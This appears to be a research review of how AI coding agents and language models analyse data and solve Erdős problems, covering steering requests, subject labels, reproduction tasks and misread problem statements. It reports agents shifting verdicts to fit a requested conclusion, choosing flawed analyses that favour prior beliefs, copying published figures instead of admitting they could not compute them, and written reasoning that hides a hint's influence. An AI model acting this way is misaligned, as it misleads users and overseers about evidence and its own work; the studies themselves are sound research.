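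Selective reporting could explain the excess, but so could good methods that the agents rarely tried. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that were not in the agents' collection. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method, but it doesn't show that the method was wrong.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

After the calculations in an analysis, someone has to decide what the numbers mean for the hypothesis. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured the two steps separately. They gave Claude Code and Codex the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy, along with much the same survey data. Each agent had to write a plan, then run its analyses, then give a verdict. Each agent did this 20 times for each version of the request.

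With a neutral request, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When asked to select results that fit the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. Yet the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex changed much less, from 3 supportive conclusions to 5, and its share of significantly negative estimates rose from 23.4% to 24.7%. So someone who checked only Claude Code's estimates would have thought the request made little difference.

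The same estimates can lead to different conclusions depending on the standard used to judge them. Suppose an agent estimates the effect of immigration on support for six policies. Two estimates are negative and significant, three are negative but not significant, and one is positive. The data support the hypothesis if the standard is a majority of negative estimates, but not if it is at least four significant negative estimates. A decision rule specifies in advance which results lead to which conclusion. Without one, the agent can choose between these standards after seeing the results.

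Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the change in Claude Code's verdicts to plans that lacked an explicit decision rule. Its plans contained such a rule in 11 of 20 runs with the neutral request and 8 of 20 with the steering request. Among the runs without a rule, at least 10 of the 12 steered ones ended in a verdict of support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral ones.

However, missing rules can't be the whole explanation. At least 6 of the 8 steered runs with a rule must have ended in support, because 18 of all 20 steered runs did. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule ended in support. Only 2 of the 20 steered conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, and in one run the agent adopted a new rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. A rule offers little protection if the agent writes it and can ignore or replace it later, so the user has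 to set the rule before the analysis and check the verdict against it.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested prompts that stated a belief that immigration reduces support for social policy. The average estimate barely changed for either agent, and verdicts supporting the belief rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. The task differed from the one used by Miao and colleagues, whose findings these results seem to contradict. Miao and colleagues' agents saw 100 results before choosing one, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to commit to a plan before seeing results, and the averages included all of their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared a stated belief with no belief, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs.

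Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, removed the estimation step altogether. They gave a model finished statistics and asked it to explain them, using four requests and four sets of results. Each combination ran 30 times. Another model then judged whether each response had misstated what the data showed:

| Results in the prompt | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for the most positive case | Request for harsh criticism |
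|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect explained by another factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Harsh criticism led the model to cast doubt on a real effect, for example by claiming that the sample was too small or the results were suspiciously uniform. The 100% in the bottom row is more surprising. When asked for the most positive case, the model mostly presented the study as good evidence of no effect, although the sample was too small to tell. These responses misstated the evidence without giving the user the desired result.

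The critical request told the model to look only for weaknesses, so its one-sided answer was partly a result of following instructions. Even so, a user who asks for tough criticism to guard against wishful thinking may get an answer that is too negative instead. Balani and Panda describe related work by Asher and colleagues (2026), who found that two coding agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary requests but shifted under some kinds of pressure.

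Other evidence suggests that a stated goal can change the estimates too. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew the true effect. Prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and did not change in the other three. They gave the data to 14 models and asked them to determine whether prices rose, to show that prices rose, or to show that prices did not rise. The request to show no rise sharply reduced the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate models under the neutral request. The overall pattern was the same when they relabeled the hospitals as stores.

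But Allen and Peterson counted every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so some of the apparent change in estimates comes from a change in how often the model reached that conclusion. Each response also contributed only one overall figure, which the model could select from several analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues counted all of an agent's estimates, so selecting a favorable one would not have changed their averages much. The two experiments are therefore compatible. A stated goal may affect which number a model reports more than which numbers it calculates.

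### Reproducing a result from partial documentation

Agents' results also differ because the request leaves out details of the method. Alizadeh and colleagues tested how much documentation an agent needs to reproduce 72 coefficients (estimated effects) from a 2014 article on immigration and social policy. They supplied the data with five levels of documentation, from little more than the research question to the complete original materials. An exact match required the same effect size and test statistic to three decimal places, and the same level of significance.

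Claude Code and Codex both matched the published coefficients exactly when they had the original code, apart from a significance marker that seems to be a misprint in the article. Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average. Codex matched 1.1% when it had only a description of the methods, and 39.4% when it also had the published results. Some of its runs were almost perfect and others matched almost nothing.

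The agents did much better at reproducing the direction and significance of each effect. With the least documentation, Claude Code got both right for 68.6% of the coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. With a description of the statistical model, both agents exceeded 91%. A written description may therefore be enough to check whether the main finding holds, but not to reproduce the same numbers.

The article left out four small details: how to handle the value 999,996 in the 1996 survey's income column, which meant that the person had not answered; how to classify the self-employment of people outside the labor force; how to group the education categories; and which country to use as the baseline. Guesses differed between runs, and the number of people in an analysis varied by up to about 1,000. The original code specified all four details. Without it, the task was underspecified, and a more capable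 agent could at best have made better guesses.

Bertran and colleagues found that documentation can also make agents' results more similar. They gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study and allowed them to depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, and the details they had to fill in did not change the conclusion. However, this was only one analysis of a famous dataset. In pilot runs, some agents had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data, so familiarity may have helped them here too.

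Gao and Xiao used agents to list and run reasonable alternatives to the main analyses in ten management-journal articles. Depending on the article and outcome, between 0% and 78% of the alternatives kept both the direction and the significance of the published result. The articles mostly did not mention the analytical choices that were most likely to overturn their results. The ten articles were not a random sample, so these figures can't show how common the problem is.

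More documentation can also make an agent less useful as an independent check. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original code and data for 221 tasks. Claude Code succeeded on 93.4% and Codex on 62.1%. Codex often failed because it couldn't fix missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the original authors' computers. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognized this every time. When the researchers added the published article, success on the full set rose slightly, but Claude Code recognized the impossible tasks only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the article instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. Someone verifying a result should therefore give the agent the data, methods and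 code, but withhold the published figures until it has finished.

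## Data analysis: identical numbers with different subject labels

The name of the subject alone may influence an analysis, even when the request doesn't state a belief or a desired result. In one experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents the same health records under different labels. Some agents read that the people in the data had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and others that they drank alcohol regularly. Three of the four agents were far more likely to conclude that alcohol causes throat cancer than that the vaccine does.

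### Three labels for the same data

Yang generated the data by computer and therefore knew the right answer to each question. In the main experiment, it was always yes:

| Field | Labels, from least to most plausible | Question | True value in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | COVID-19 vaccination; "exposure X"; regular alcohol use | Does the exposure affect the risk of pharyngeal (throat) cancer? | Odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9 |
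| Elections | United States; "country X"; Venezuela (all 2024) | Did fraud shift the winner's margin by more than 0.5 points? | 0.9 points |
| Military forecasts for 2028 | China against Taiwan; "state A" against an island, "state B"; Turkey against Cyprus | Is the attacker more likely than not to succeed decisively? | 58% chance |

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each field's dataset had ten versions, and every agent analyzed each version five times under each label. There were 1,800 runs in total, and each percentage for one agent and one label is based on 50 of them. The agents could write code and fit any number of statistical models, but had to finish with an estimate and a yes or no answer.

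A prior belief is a judgment of how likely a claim is before seeing any evidence from the case at hand. Yang measured the models' prior beliefs separately by asking which of two claims was more likely, for example that alcohol or that vaccination increases the risk of this cancer. With three pairs of claims, both orders, nine wordings of the question and three of the claims, each model made 162 comparisons per field. Yang turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

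$$\Pr(j \succ k) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{e^{\theta_j} + e^{\theta_k}}$$

The left side is the probability that the model picks claim $j$ over claim $k$, and $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$ are the scores of the two claims. If the scores differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring claim about 88% of the time. The ranking matched the order in the table in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and field. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked the unnamed military attack least likely to succeed.

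These scores measure how consistently a model ranks one claim above another, but not the probability it assigns to either. A model that assigned 51% to the alcohol claim and 50% to the vaccine claim could pick the alcohol claim every time, as could one that assigned them 99% and 1%.

### Why adjusting for later events can hide a real effect

In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 records showing who had been exposed, who was later diagnosed with pharyngeal cancer, and details such as age, earlier illnesses and doctor visits before the study began. The agent had to decide which of these details to adjust for. Age is a typical confounder because it can affect both the exposure and the disease, so a fair analysis compares exposed and unexposed people of the same age. Adjusting for the confounders from before the exposure gave the correct odds ratio.

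The records also contained doctor visits and medications from the follow-up period, after the exposure. Adjusting for these made the harm look smaller, and one method could make the exposure look protective.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose an exposure causes cancer only by causing chronic inflammation of the throat:

| | Cancer among exposed | Cancer among unexposed |
|---|---|---|
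| People with inflammation | 240 of 6,000 (4%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| People without inflammation | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 80 of 8,000 (1%) |
| Everyone | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) | 160 of 10,000 (1.6%) |

The bottom row shows the real effect, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Inflammation is a mediator, a step on the path from exposure to disease. An analyst who adjusts for it compares people within each of the first two rows, where exposure makes no difference, and wrongly concludes that exposure is harmless. The number of medications a person takes could be a sign of inflammation, so adjusting for that number could also remove part of the effect.

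This mistake can also make an effect look larger. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. More education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 points after they adjusted for smoking. Education also reduced smoking, which prevented some cancers, and the adjustment removed that benefit.

### Longer searches and different analyses

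GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in all 50 alcohol runs but in only 6 of 50 vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap was 84 points for Claude and 70 for Gemini. The estimated odds ratios were also lower under the vaccine label. The election and military tasks showed weaker differences in the same direction: the models found more fraud in Venezuela and estimated better odds of success for Turkey.

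GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception. Its yes-or-no answers hardly changed with the label in the medical and military tasks, but they changed somewhat in the election task. Yang judged from the model's reasoning that it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results.

To see how the other agents reached different answers, Yang found when each run first fitted the correct medical analysis, then counted the commands that followed. Yang also repeated the medical task with a second dataset, in which the exposure had no effect. The results were the reverse of those in the first dataset, as adjusting for the earlier confounders correctly showed no effect, while adjusting for the later visits and medications falsely suggested harm.

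Each cell in the table gives the figure for the alcohol dataset first and the vaccine dataset second. A "flawed analysis" is any analysis that adjusts for the later visits or medications.

| Agent | Further commands, harmful exposure | Further commands, no effect | Chose flawed analysis, harmful exposure | Chose flawed analysis, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
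| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0 / 19.2 | 17.6 / 14.2 | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9 / 4.2 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 / 5.2 | 4.8 / 5.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

When the correct analysis showed harm, all four agents kept working longer under the vaccine label, though for Sol the difference was negligible. Claude ran about four times as many further commands under the vaccine label as under the alcohol label, and usually settled on an analysis that made the harm look smaller.

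### What the no-effect dataset tests

An agent could have a legitimate reason to choose different analyses for different labels. Vaccinated people may see doctors more often, which may make them more likely to have a cancer found. An agent might therefore adjust for doctor visits when studying a vaccine but not when studying alcohol. But this reason comes from the label, so it should apply equally in both datasets.

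Claude's choices don't fit this explanation. Under the vaccine label, it chose the flawed analysis in 66% of runs when that analysis reduced an apparent harm, and in none when it would have created one. For GLM-5.2, the rates were 72% and 0%. The alcohol runs are weaker evidence that the agents were defending prior beliefs. If they were defending a belief that alcohol is harmful, they should have used the flawed analysis more often when it produced a sign of harm. Only Gemini did, with its rate rising from 0% to 12%, while GLM-5.2's rate fell from 40% to 20%.

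The final answers still followed the labels. The correct answer was now no, so every yes in this table is an error:

| Agent | Vaccine | Exposure X | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% |

The label affected Sol the least, but Sol was still wrong in about a third of its runs. Under the vaccine label, it was wrong more often than any other agent. An agent that applies the same rule to every subject is consistent, but it can still be wrong if the rule is poor.

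The choice of analysis can't explain most of the gaps in this table. Claude never used the flawed analysis here, and its average odds ratio was nearly the same under all three labels, yet it reported harm in 24% of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs. For GLM-5.2, flawed analyses could account for at most 20 points of the 56-point gap between the vaccine and alcohol. Much of the difference therefore arose when the agents interpreted their estimates. The same is true of Gemini in the first dataset, where it used the flawed analysis in only 8% of vaccine runs but had a 70-point gap.

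### Instability, prior knowledge or a defended belief

Yang distinguishes three explanations, each needing more evidence than the one before. The first is instability, in which the answer changes with the label for no particular reason. The experiment clearly shows that answers changed with the label, but arbitrary changes would go in different directions for different agents and subjects. Instead, across the three fields, agents said yes most often under the label the models generally ranked as most plausible and least often under the one they ranked as least plausible.

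The gaps in conclusions were also larger where the prior scores were further apart, but this is limited evidence because the twelve comparisons come from only three fields. Medicine had widely separated scores and the largest gaps, but it also differed from the other fields in many other ways.

The second explanation is reasonable use of prior knowledge. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the same data can justify different conclusions. Suppose the data favor harm by 4 to 1, after allowing for the chance that some hidden difference between the groups caused the result. A prior probability of 90% that alcohol causes this cancer would rise to about 97%, while a prior probability of 2% for the vaccine would rise to only about 8%. An analyst could properly answer yes for alcohol and no for the vaccine.

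Models can combine what a variable's name suggests with what the numbers show. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models worked examples of physical formulas, such as how far a beam bends. A beam's depth matters much more than its width, but the two were always equal in the examples, so the numbers couldn't show which mattered more. The models mostly followed the names, and swapping the names usually reversed the pattern of their predictions. As the researchers replaced more of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, four of the five models moved toward the data much as Bayes' rule would predict.

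Prior knowledge is a good explanation for different verdicts, but a worse one for different estimates. Yang asked for the odds ratio from the agent's preferred analysis, and that number should depend on the label only if the label gives a reason to choose a different analysis. Nobody can calculate how large a gap in verdicts would have been reasonable, because the scores don't measure how probable the models considered each claim.

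It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer, because the prompt asked for the agent's "best causal interpretation" without saying whether to use outside knowledge. An agent that found no harm from the vaccine was wrong about the synthetic dataset, but its answer agreed with the evidence about real vaccines. A real dataset might have given the agents other reasons to doubt or trust the result, such as the source of the records.

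The third explanation is motivated reasoning, which means searching for, using or judging evidence selectively to favor a conclusion one already holds. The longer searches and the reversal in Claude's choices suggest this but don't prove it. A careful analyst also looks harder at a surprising result, since it is more likely to come from a mistake. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that rational and motivated learning often look similar in people too. Still, checking only surprising results biases the outcome, because errors that support the expected answer go uncaught. In the medical task, the extra checks also often led to the wrong analysis.

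An agent's explanation may not show why it did what it did. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions and found that language models could switch to the hinted option while their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the hint. They detected this more reliably from the models' internal activity than from the written reasoning. Yang relied partly on commands and fitted models, which are better evidence of what an agent did than its own account but don't show why.

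Other studies have found mixed results. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models and found that, without an assigned persona, the models did not seem to show the motivated reasoning seen in people. Those tasks gave the models much less freedom than a data analysis, which may be why the results differ. When Miao and colleagues assigned opposing beliefs to agents, the agents' results differed even after the researchers fixed the quantity to estimate. Yang's agents had no assigned beliefs, so the labels alone had to evoke the relevant ones.

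People make similar errors. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) found that people's answers became politically polarized and less accurate when the same data were described as coming from a gun control study. The polarization was greater among people who were better with numbers, so analytical skill does not reliably prevent these errors.

### How much a more exact request helped

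The original medical request did not name the estimand. It first asked whether the exposure was "associated" with cancer and later asked for a causal interpretation. Yang tested two versions with more precise wording on GLM-5.2, using the dataset with a harmful exposure. The first added a sentence saying that the target was the total causal effect of the exposure on disease incidence. The second kept that sentence and made it clearer that the follow-up visits and medications came after the exposure.

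| Request | Found harm, vaccine | Found harm, alcohol | Gap | Gap in odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 points | 0.41 |
| Estimand stated | 28% | 100% | 72 points | 0.33 |
| Estimand and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 points | 0.15 |

Stating the estimand rules out the flawed analysis in principle. In the throat inflammation example, the total effect includes cancers that the exposure causes through inflammation, so an analysis that removes them estimates a different effect. The agent still has to recognize which variables lie on that path, and it needs to know their timing to do so.

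In the second step, Yang changed the outcome's wording as well as the timing, replacing "a first (incident) pharyngeal cancer diagnosis recorded during the observation period" with "incident pharyngeal cancer." A recorded diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor, which gives an analyst some reason to adjust for visits. The new wording weakens that reason, so the drop from 72 to 54 points may come partly from the clearer outcome. The original data dictionary also described both variables as measured during follow-up, so the agent had most of the timing information before Yang emphasized it.

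Together, the two steps removed 34 points (about 39%) of the 88-point gap in verdicts and about 63% of the gap in odds ratios. This suggests that the clearer request reduced differences in the analyses more than differences in the conclusions. Neither version specified a decision rule or whether the agent should rely on the data alone. A user could ask separately what the dataset shows under the stated analysis and what the agent concludes after considering other evidence, to see how much of the conclusion came from the data.

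GLM-5.2 had the widest gap of the four agents, so the other agents might respond differently. Each run was a single session with no user to question the agent's choices. A statistician watching the agent adjust for later medications could have objected before it reached a conclusion, though a user without statistical training might not have noticed the problem.

### Neutral labels and their cost

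Another remedy is to hide the subject. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, proposes replacing names with codes, running the coded and named versions in separate sessions, and comparing the answers. In one test, Claude ranked genes as possible targets for cancer drugs. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first for colorectal cancer under its own name and fifth as "Gene_088". It ranked first partly because drugs against it exist, which was not in the data. Across four cancers, hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20 genes, though some of that may be run-to-run variation. Both versions found the same 11 targets of approved drugs.

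Codes don't always hide the subject. The mutation rate of KRAS in colorectal cancer, 42%, is so high that a model can identify the gene from that number alone. Cuccarese argues only that comparing coded and named analyses shows how much the names matter, not that coded analyses are better.

Yang's results support that caution. In the dataset with no effect, all four agents made more errors with the neutral label "exposure X" than with the vaccine label. This is because a neutral label removes correct expectations as well as incorrect ones, and the expectation that the vaccine was harmless happened to match the data.

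Scientists have long used a similar method called blind analysis. Stanford News (2015) describes how software hides the true results, for example by scrambling labels, until researchers have made most of their choices. Analyses added after they see the results are considered less credible. Evidence that this helps people is mixed. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes an experimenter who measured nerve-cell structures in two groups of animals. The experimenter found no significant difference when the group labels were hidden, but found the structures about 20% smaller in one group when the labels were visible.

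By contrast, *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials* (Iflaifel, Sprange and colleagues, 2023) compared 152 trials and found significant results at the same rate, 28%, whether or not the statistician knew who had received which treatment. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 2.13, so the study can't rule out a sizable effect. Trial staff said the main benefit of letting statisticians see the labels was that they understood the data in context and made fewer wrong assumptions.

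Hiding variable names also removes context that models can use. In a separate test with real scientific data, Ma and colleagues measured how well models predicted a number from examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Showing the real variable names raised the median score by 0.34 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), which used 250 examples per dataset, hiding the names raised the average error rate by only 1.1 percentage points, and results improved on two of the eight datasets.

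Numbers can affect a model's answers as much as names. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini was worse at predicting cuts to companies' credit ratings when names and figures were removed from transcripts of company calls. They point out that 10,000 layoffs may signal distress at a failing retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology firm. Nearly 60% of the loss came from the model judging the same passage differently.

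These are all prediction tasks, in which more examples can make up for missing names. Causal questions are harder because more rows alone can't show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. If Yang had renamed the follow-up medications "variable 17" and removed their description, an agent would have had no good way to tell that it shouldn't adjust for them. The neutral version avoided this problem by hiding only the exposure's name.

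A professional can do the same by replacing the names of the exposure or the groups with codes and keeping the timing, units and meaning of every other variable. If the choice of adjustments depends on what the exposure is, the model can write the analysis plan in one session, given the real names and the data dictionary but no results, and apply the plan to the coded data in a second session.

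## Mathematics: problems answered as written and not as intended

In Yang's vaccine experiment, an agent could be wrong about the synthetic data and right about real vaccines, because the request did not make clear which of the two it was about. Mathematics makes it easier to tell a wrong answer from a correct answer to an unintended question. Other people can check whether a proof establishes its statement, but even a flawless proof can be worthless if that statement isn't the one the problem's author cared about.

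Many of the examples come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on the Erdős Problems website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Erdős sometimes worded a problem unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

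### Erdős Problem 728

This problem concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975), in *On the Prime Factors of $\binom{2n}{n}$*, considered whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, where $a$ and $b$ are each larger than some fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$, and

$$a + b > n + C \log n$$

for a constant $C$. They asked whether this fraction can be a whole number:

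$$\frac{n!\,(a+b-n)!}{a!\,b!}$$

Setting $a = b = n$ easily answers the question as written. Then $a+b-n$ also equals $n$, so the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal and its value is 1. The other conditions hold if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and $n$ is large enough.

The text just before the question suggests its intended meaning. Erdős had already shown that $n!/(a!\,b!)$ can't be a whole number once $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by more than a certain multiple of $\log n$. In the new question, the four mathematicians multiply that fraction by $(a+b-n)!$, presumably to see whether $a+b$ can then go slightly past that limit. But the paper gives only a lower limit for $a+b$, and the lack of an upper limit allows the trivial solution.

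The case $n = 10$ shows the difference. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

| $a$ | $b$ | Gap, $a+b-n$ | Value of the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The trivial solution has a gap far larger than $\log n$. With 7 and 5, the gap is close to $\log n$ and the fraction is still a whole number, but changing 7 to 8 makes the fraction no longer whole. The harder question is whether solutions like 7 and 5 exist when the gap must be a given multiple of $\log n$, whatever multiple is chosen.

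In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress if they mentioned that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. Their impression is the only evidence that the framing mattered.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Barreto announced a proof on January 4, 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, had used it to produce a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. The website's statement of the problem was vague at the time, and the proof settled only one version of it. The paper does not give the exact wording of that version, so it was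 not necessarily the trivial one. Forum participants discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed that the proof was a partial result. On January 5, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified as the intended one. The model replied that it could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on January 6.

The final theorem covers any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. It establishes that the fraction is a whole number for infinitely many choices of $a$, $b$ and $n$ with

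$$\varepsilon n \le a, b \le (1-\varepsilon)n \quad \text{and} \quad C_1 \log n < a+b-n < C_2 \log n.$$

These conditions add two upper limits to the 1975 question, one on $a$ and $b$ separately and one on their sum. Either limit would rule out the trivial solution. The theorem answers the problem whichever limit Erdős intended, because it satisfies both.

In the proof, $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m+k$, where $k$ is the gap. The fraction is then a whole number exactly when $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$, the latter being the number of ways to choose $m$ objects from $2m$. In the table's second row, $m = 5$ and $k = 2$, and 21 divides 252 to give 12. To prove that one number divides another, it is enough to show that every prime factor of the first occurs at least as often in the second.

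By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when adding $m$ to itself in base $p$. In base 2, for example, 5 is 101, and 101 + 101 involves two carries, which matches 252 = 2 × 2 × 63. The proof therefore needs an $m$ that produces many carries in base $p$ for every small prime $p$, while none of the numbers from $m+1$ to $m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. It counts the values of $m$ between $M$ and $2M$ that fail either condition. When $M$ is large, these values don't fill the range, so at least one $m$ works.

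The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously." Barreto supplied no mathematical idea for the proof, but participants on the forum supplied the question, which was an essential part of the work. Tao thinks the faulty wording helps explain why nobody had published a solution. Carl Pomerance has since shown that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. The lesson of Problem 728 concerns how the problem was stated, not the ability to solve it, because AI has since proved far harder results, including a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

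Erdős is dead, so nobody can check with him whether the forum interpreted his problem correctly. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page with a corrected formal version, concludes only that the theorem "appears" to answer the question in the intended spirit.

### Fifty correct answers to unintended questions

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how common this problem is. In December 2025 they gave 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia includes a step that checks its own proofs, and 212 of its answers passed. Mathematicians then graded these answers, setting aside 12 as unclear, partly because some of the questions were open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

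| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Sixty-three answers were technically correct, but about four in five of those answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Of the 13 that answered the intended problem, only 4 seemed new. The other 9 problems already had solutions in the literature.

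The most common cause was missing context. Bloom's website defines its technical terms, but Aletheia was not given the definitions. One such term is "convolution," a way of combining two sequences of numbers. The sixth term of an additive convolution is the sum of the products of all pairs of entries, one from each sequence, whose positions add up to 6, such as 2 and 4. A Dirichlet convolution instead uses pairs whose positions multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Both are standard, so a model given only the word "convolution" has to guess. Including the definitions in the prompt would have prevented these wrong guesses, although the model might then have failed to solve the intended problem.

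Other errors were in the source. Problem 75 asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists (a graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines). Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution, but outside experts told the researchers that the wording was not what Erdős had intended. Bloom's website had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, where it was already flawed, so even a careful reading of the prompt would not have revealed the error. In a stronger version of the problem, the website's wording lacked a limit on the number of points, and the solution used a graph with more points than the intended limit allows.

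The 50 unintended answers do not mean that Aletheia misread most of the problems, because an unintended reading often makes a problem much easier, and misread problems are therefore overrepresented among the correct proofs. Suppose a model misreads 10 of 100 hard problems and solves 8 of them, but solves only 2 of the 90 it reads correctly. Then 8 of its 10 correct proofs answer the wrong question, even though it misread only a tenth of the problems. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, similarly assumes that wrongly formalized conjectures are probably easier to resolve than correct ones. When a model quickly solves a problem that has been open for decades, it is therefore worth rereading the problem to check that the model answered the intended question.

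Graders also disagreed about whether an answer was correct. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth found a step too loosely justified, and they still disagreed after a debate. Feng and colleagues had to check the proofs, but they spent the most effort finding out whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

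### Three sources of faulty formal statements

A Lean proof needs a statement written in Lean, and translating a problem into it can introduce new errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 such statements, started at Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open research problems. It classifies faulty statements by where the fault began. The last column counts the errors that contributors had fixed:

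| Level | What went wrong | Example | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The source was clear and accurate, but the Lean version did not match it | A definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients that no polynomial could satisfy | 252 |
| Underspecified | The source was accurate but left out a detail | A question about numbers up to $N$ that did not mention that $N$ must be large | 23 |
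| Source | The source did not express what its author meant | Problem 728 without its upper limit | 16 |

The example of a bad translation shows how small the mistake can be. The definition required all the coefficients to be odd, when it should have required this only up to the highest power that occurs. Every coefficient written in $x^2 + 3x + 1$ is odd, but Lean also gives the polynomial a coefficient of 0 for $x^3$, $x^4$ and every higher power. Since 0 is even, the polynomial doesn't meet the definition.

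Translation errors made up 87% of the total, but the total includes only errors that someone noticed. A Lean expert can find a bad translation by comparing it with the source. Finding a missing detail takes knowledge of the field, and correcting a faulty source means working out what its author meant, so these two kinds of error may be more likely to remain.

Problem 978 shows how trying to write a formal statement can improve the original. It concerns a polynomial $f$ whose highest power is $k$, and originally asked, "Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k-2)-power-free?" A number is $j$-power-free if no prime raised to the power $j$ divides it. For example, 12 is 3-power-free because no prime cubed divides it, but not 2-power-free because $2^2$ does.

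After several attempts to formalize the problem, its wording included three new conditions: $k$ is greater than 3, $k$ is not a power of two, and for every prime $p$ there is some $n$ for which $p^{k-2}$ does not divide $f(n)$.

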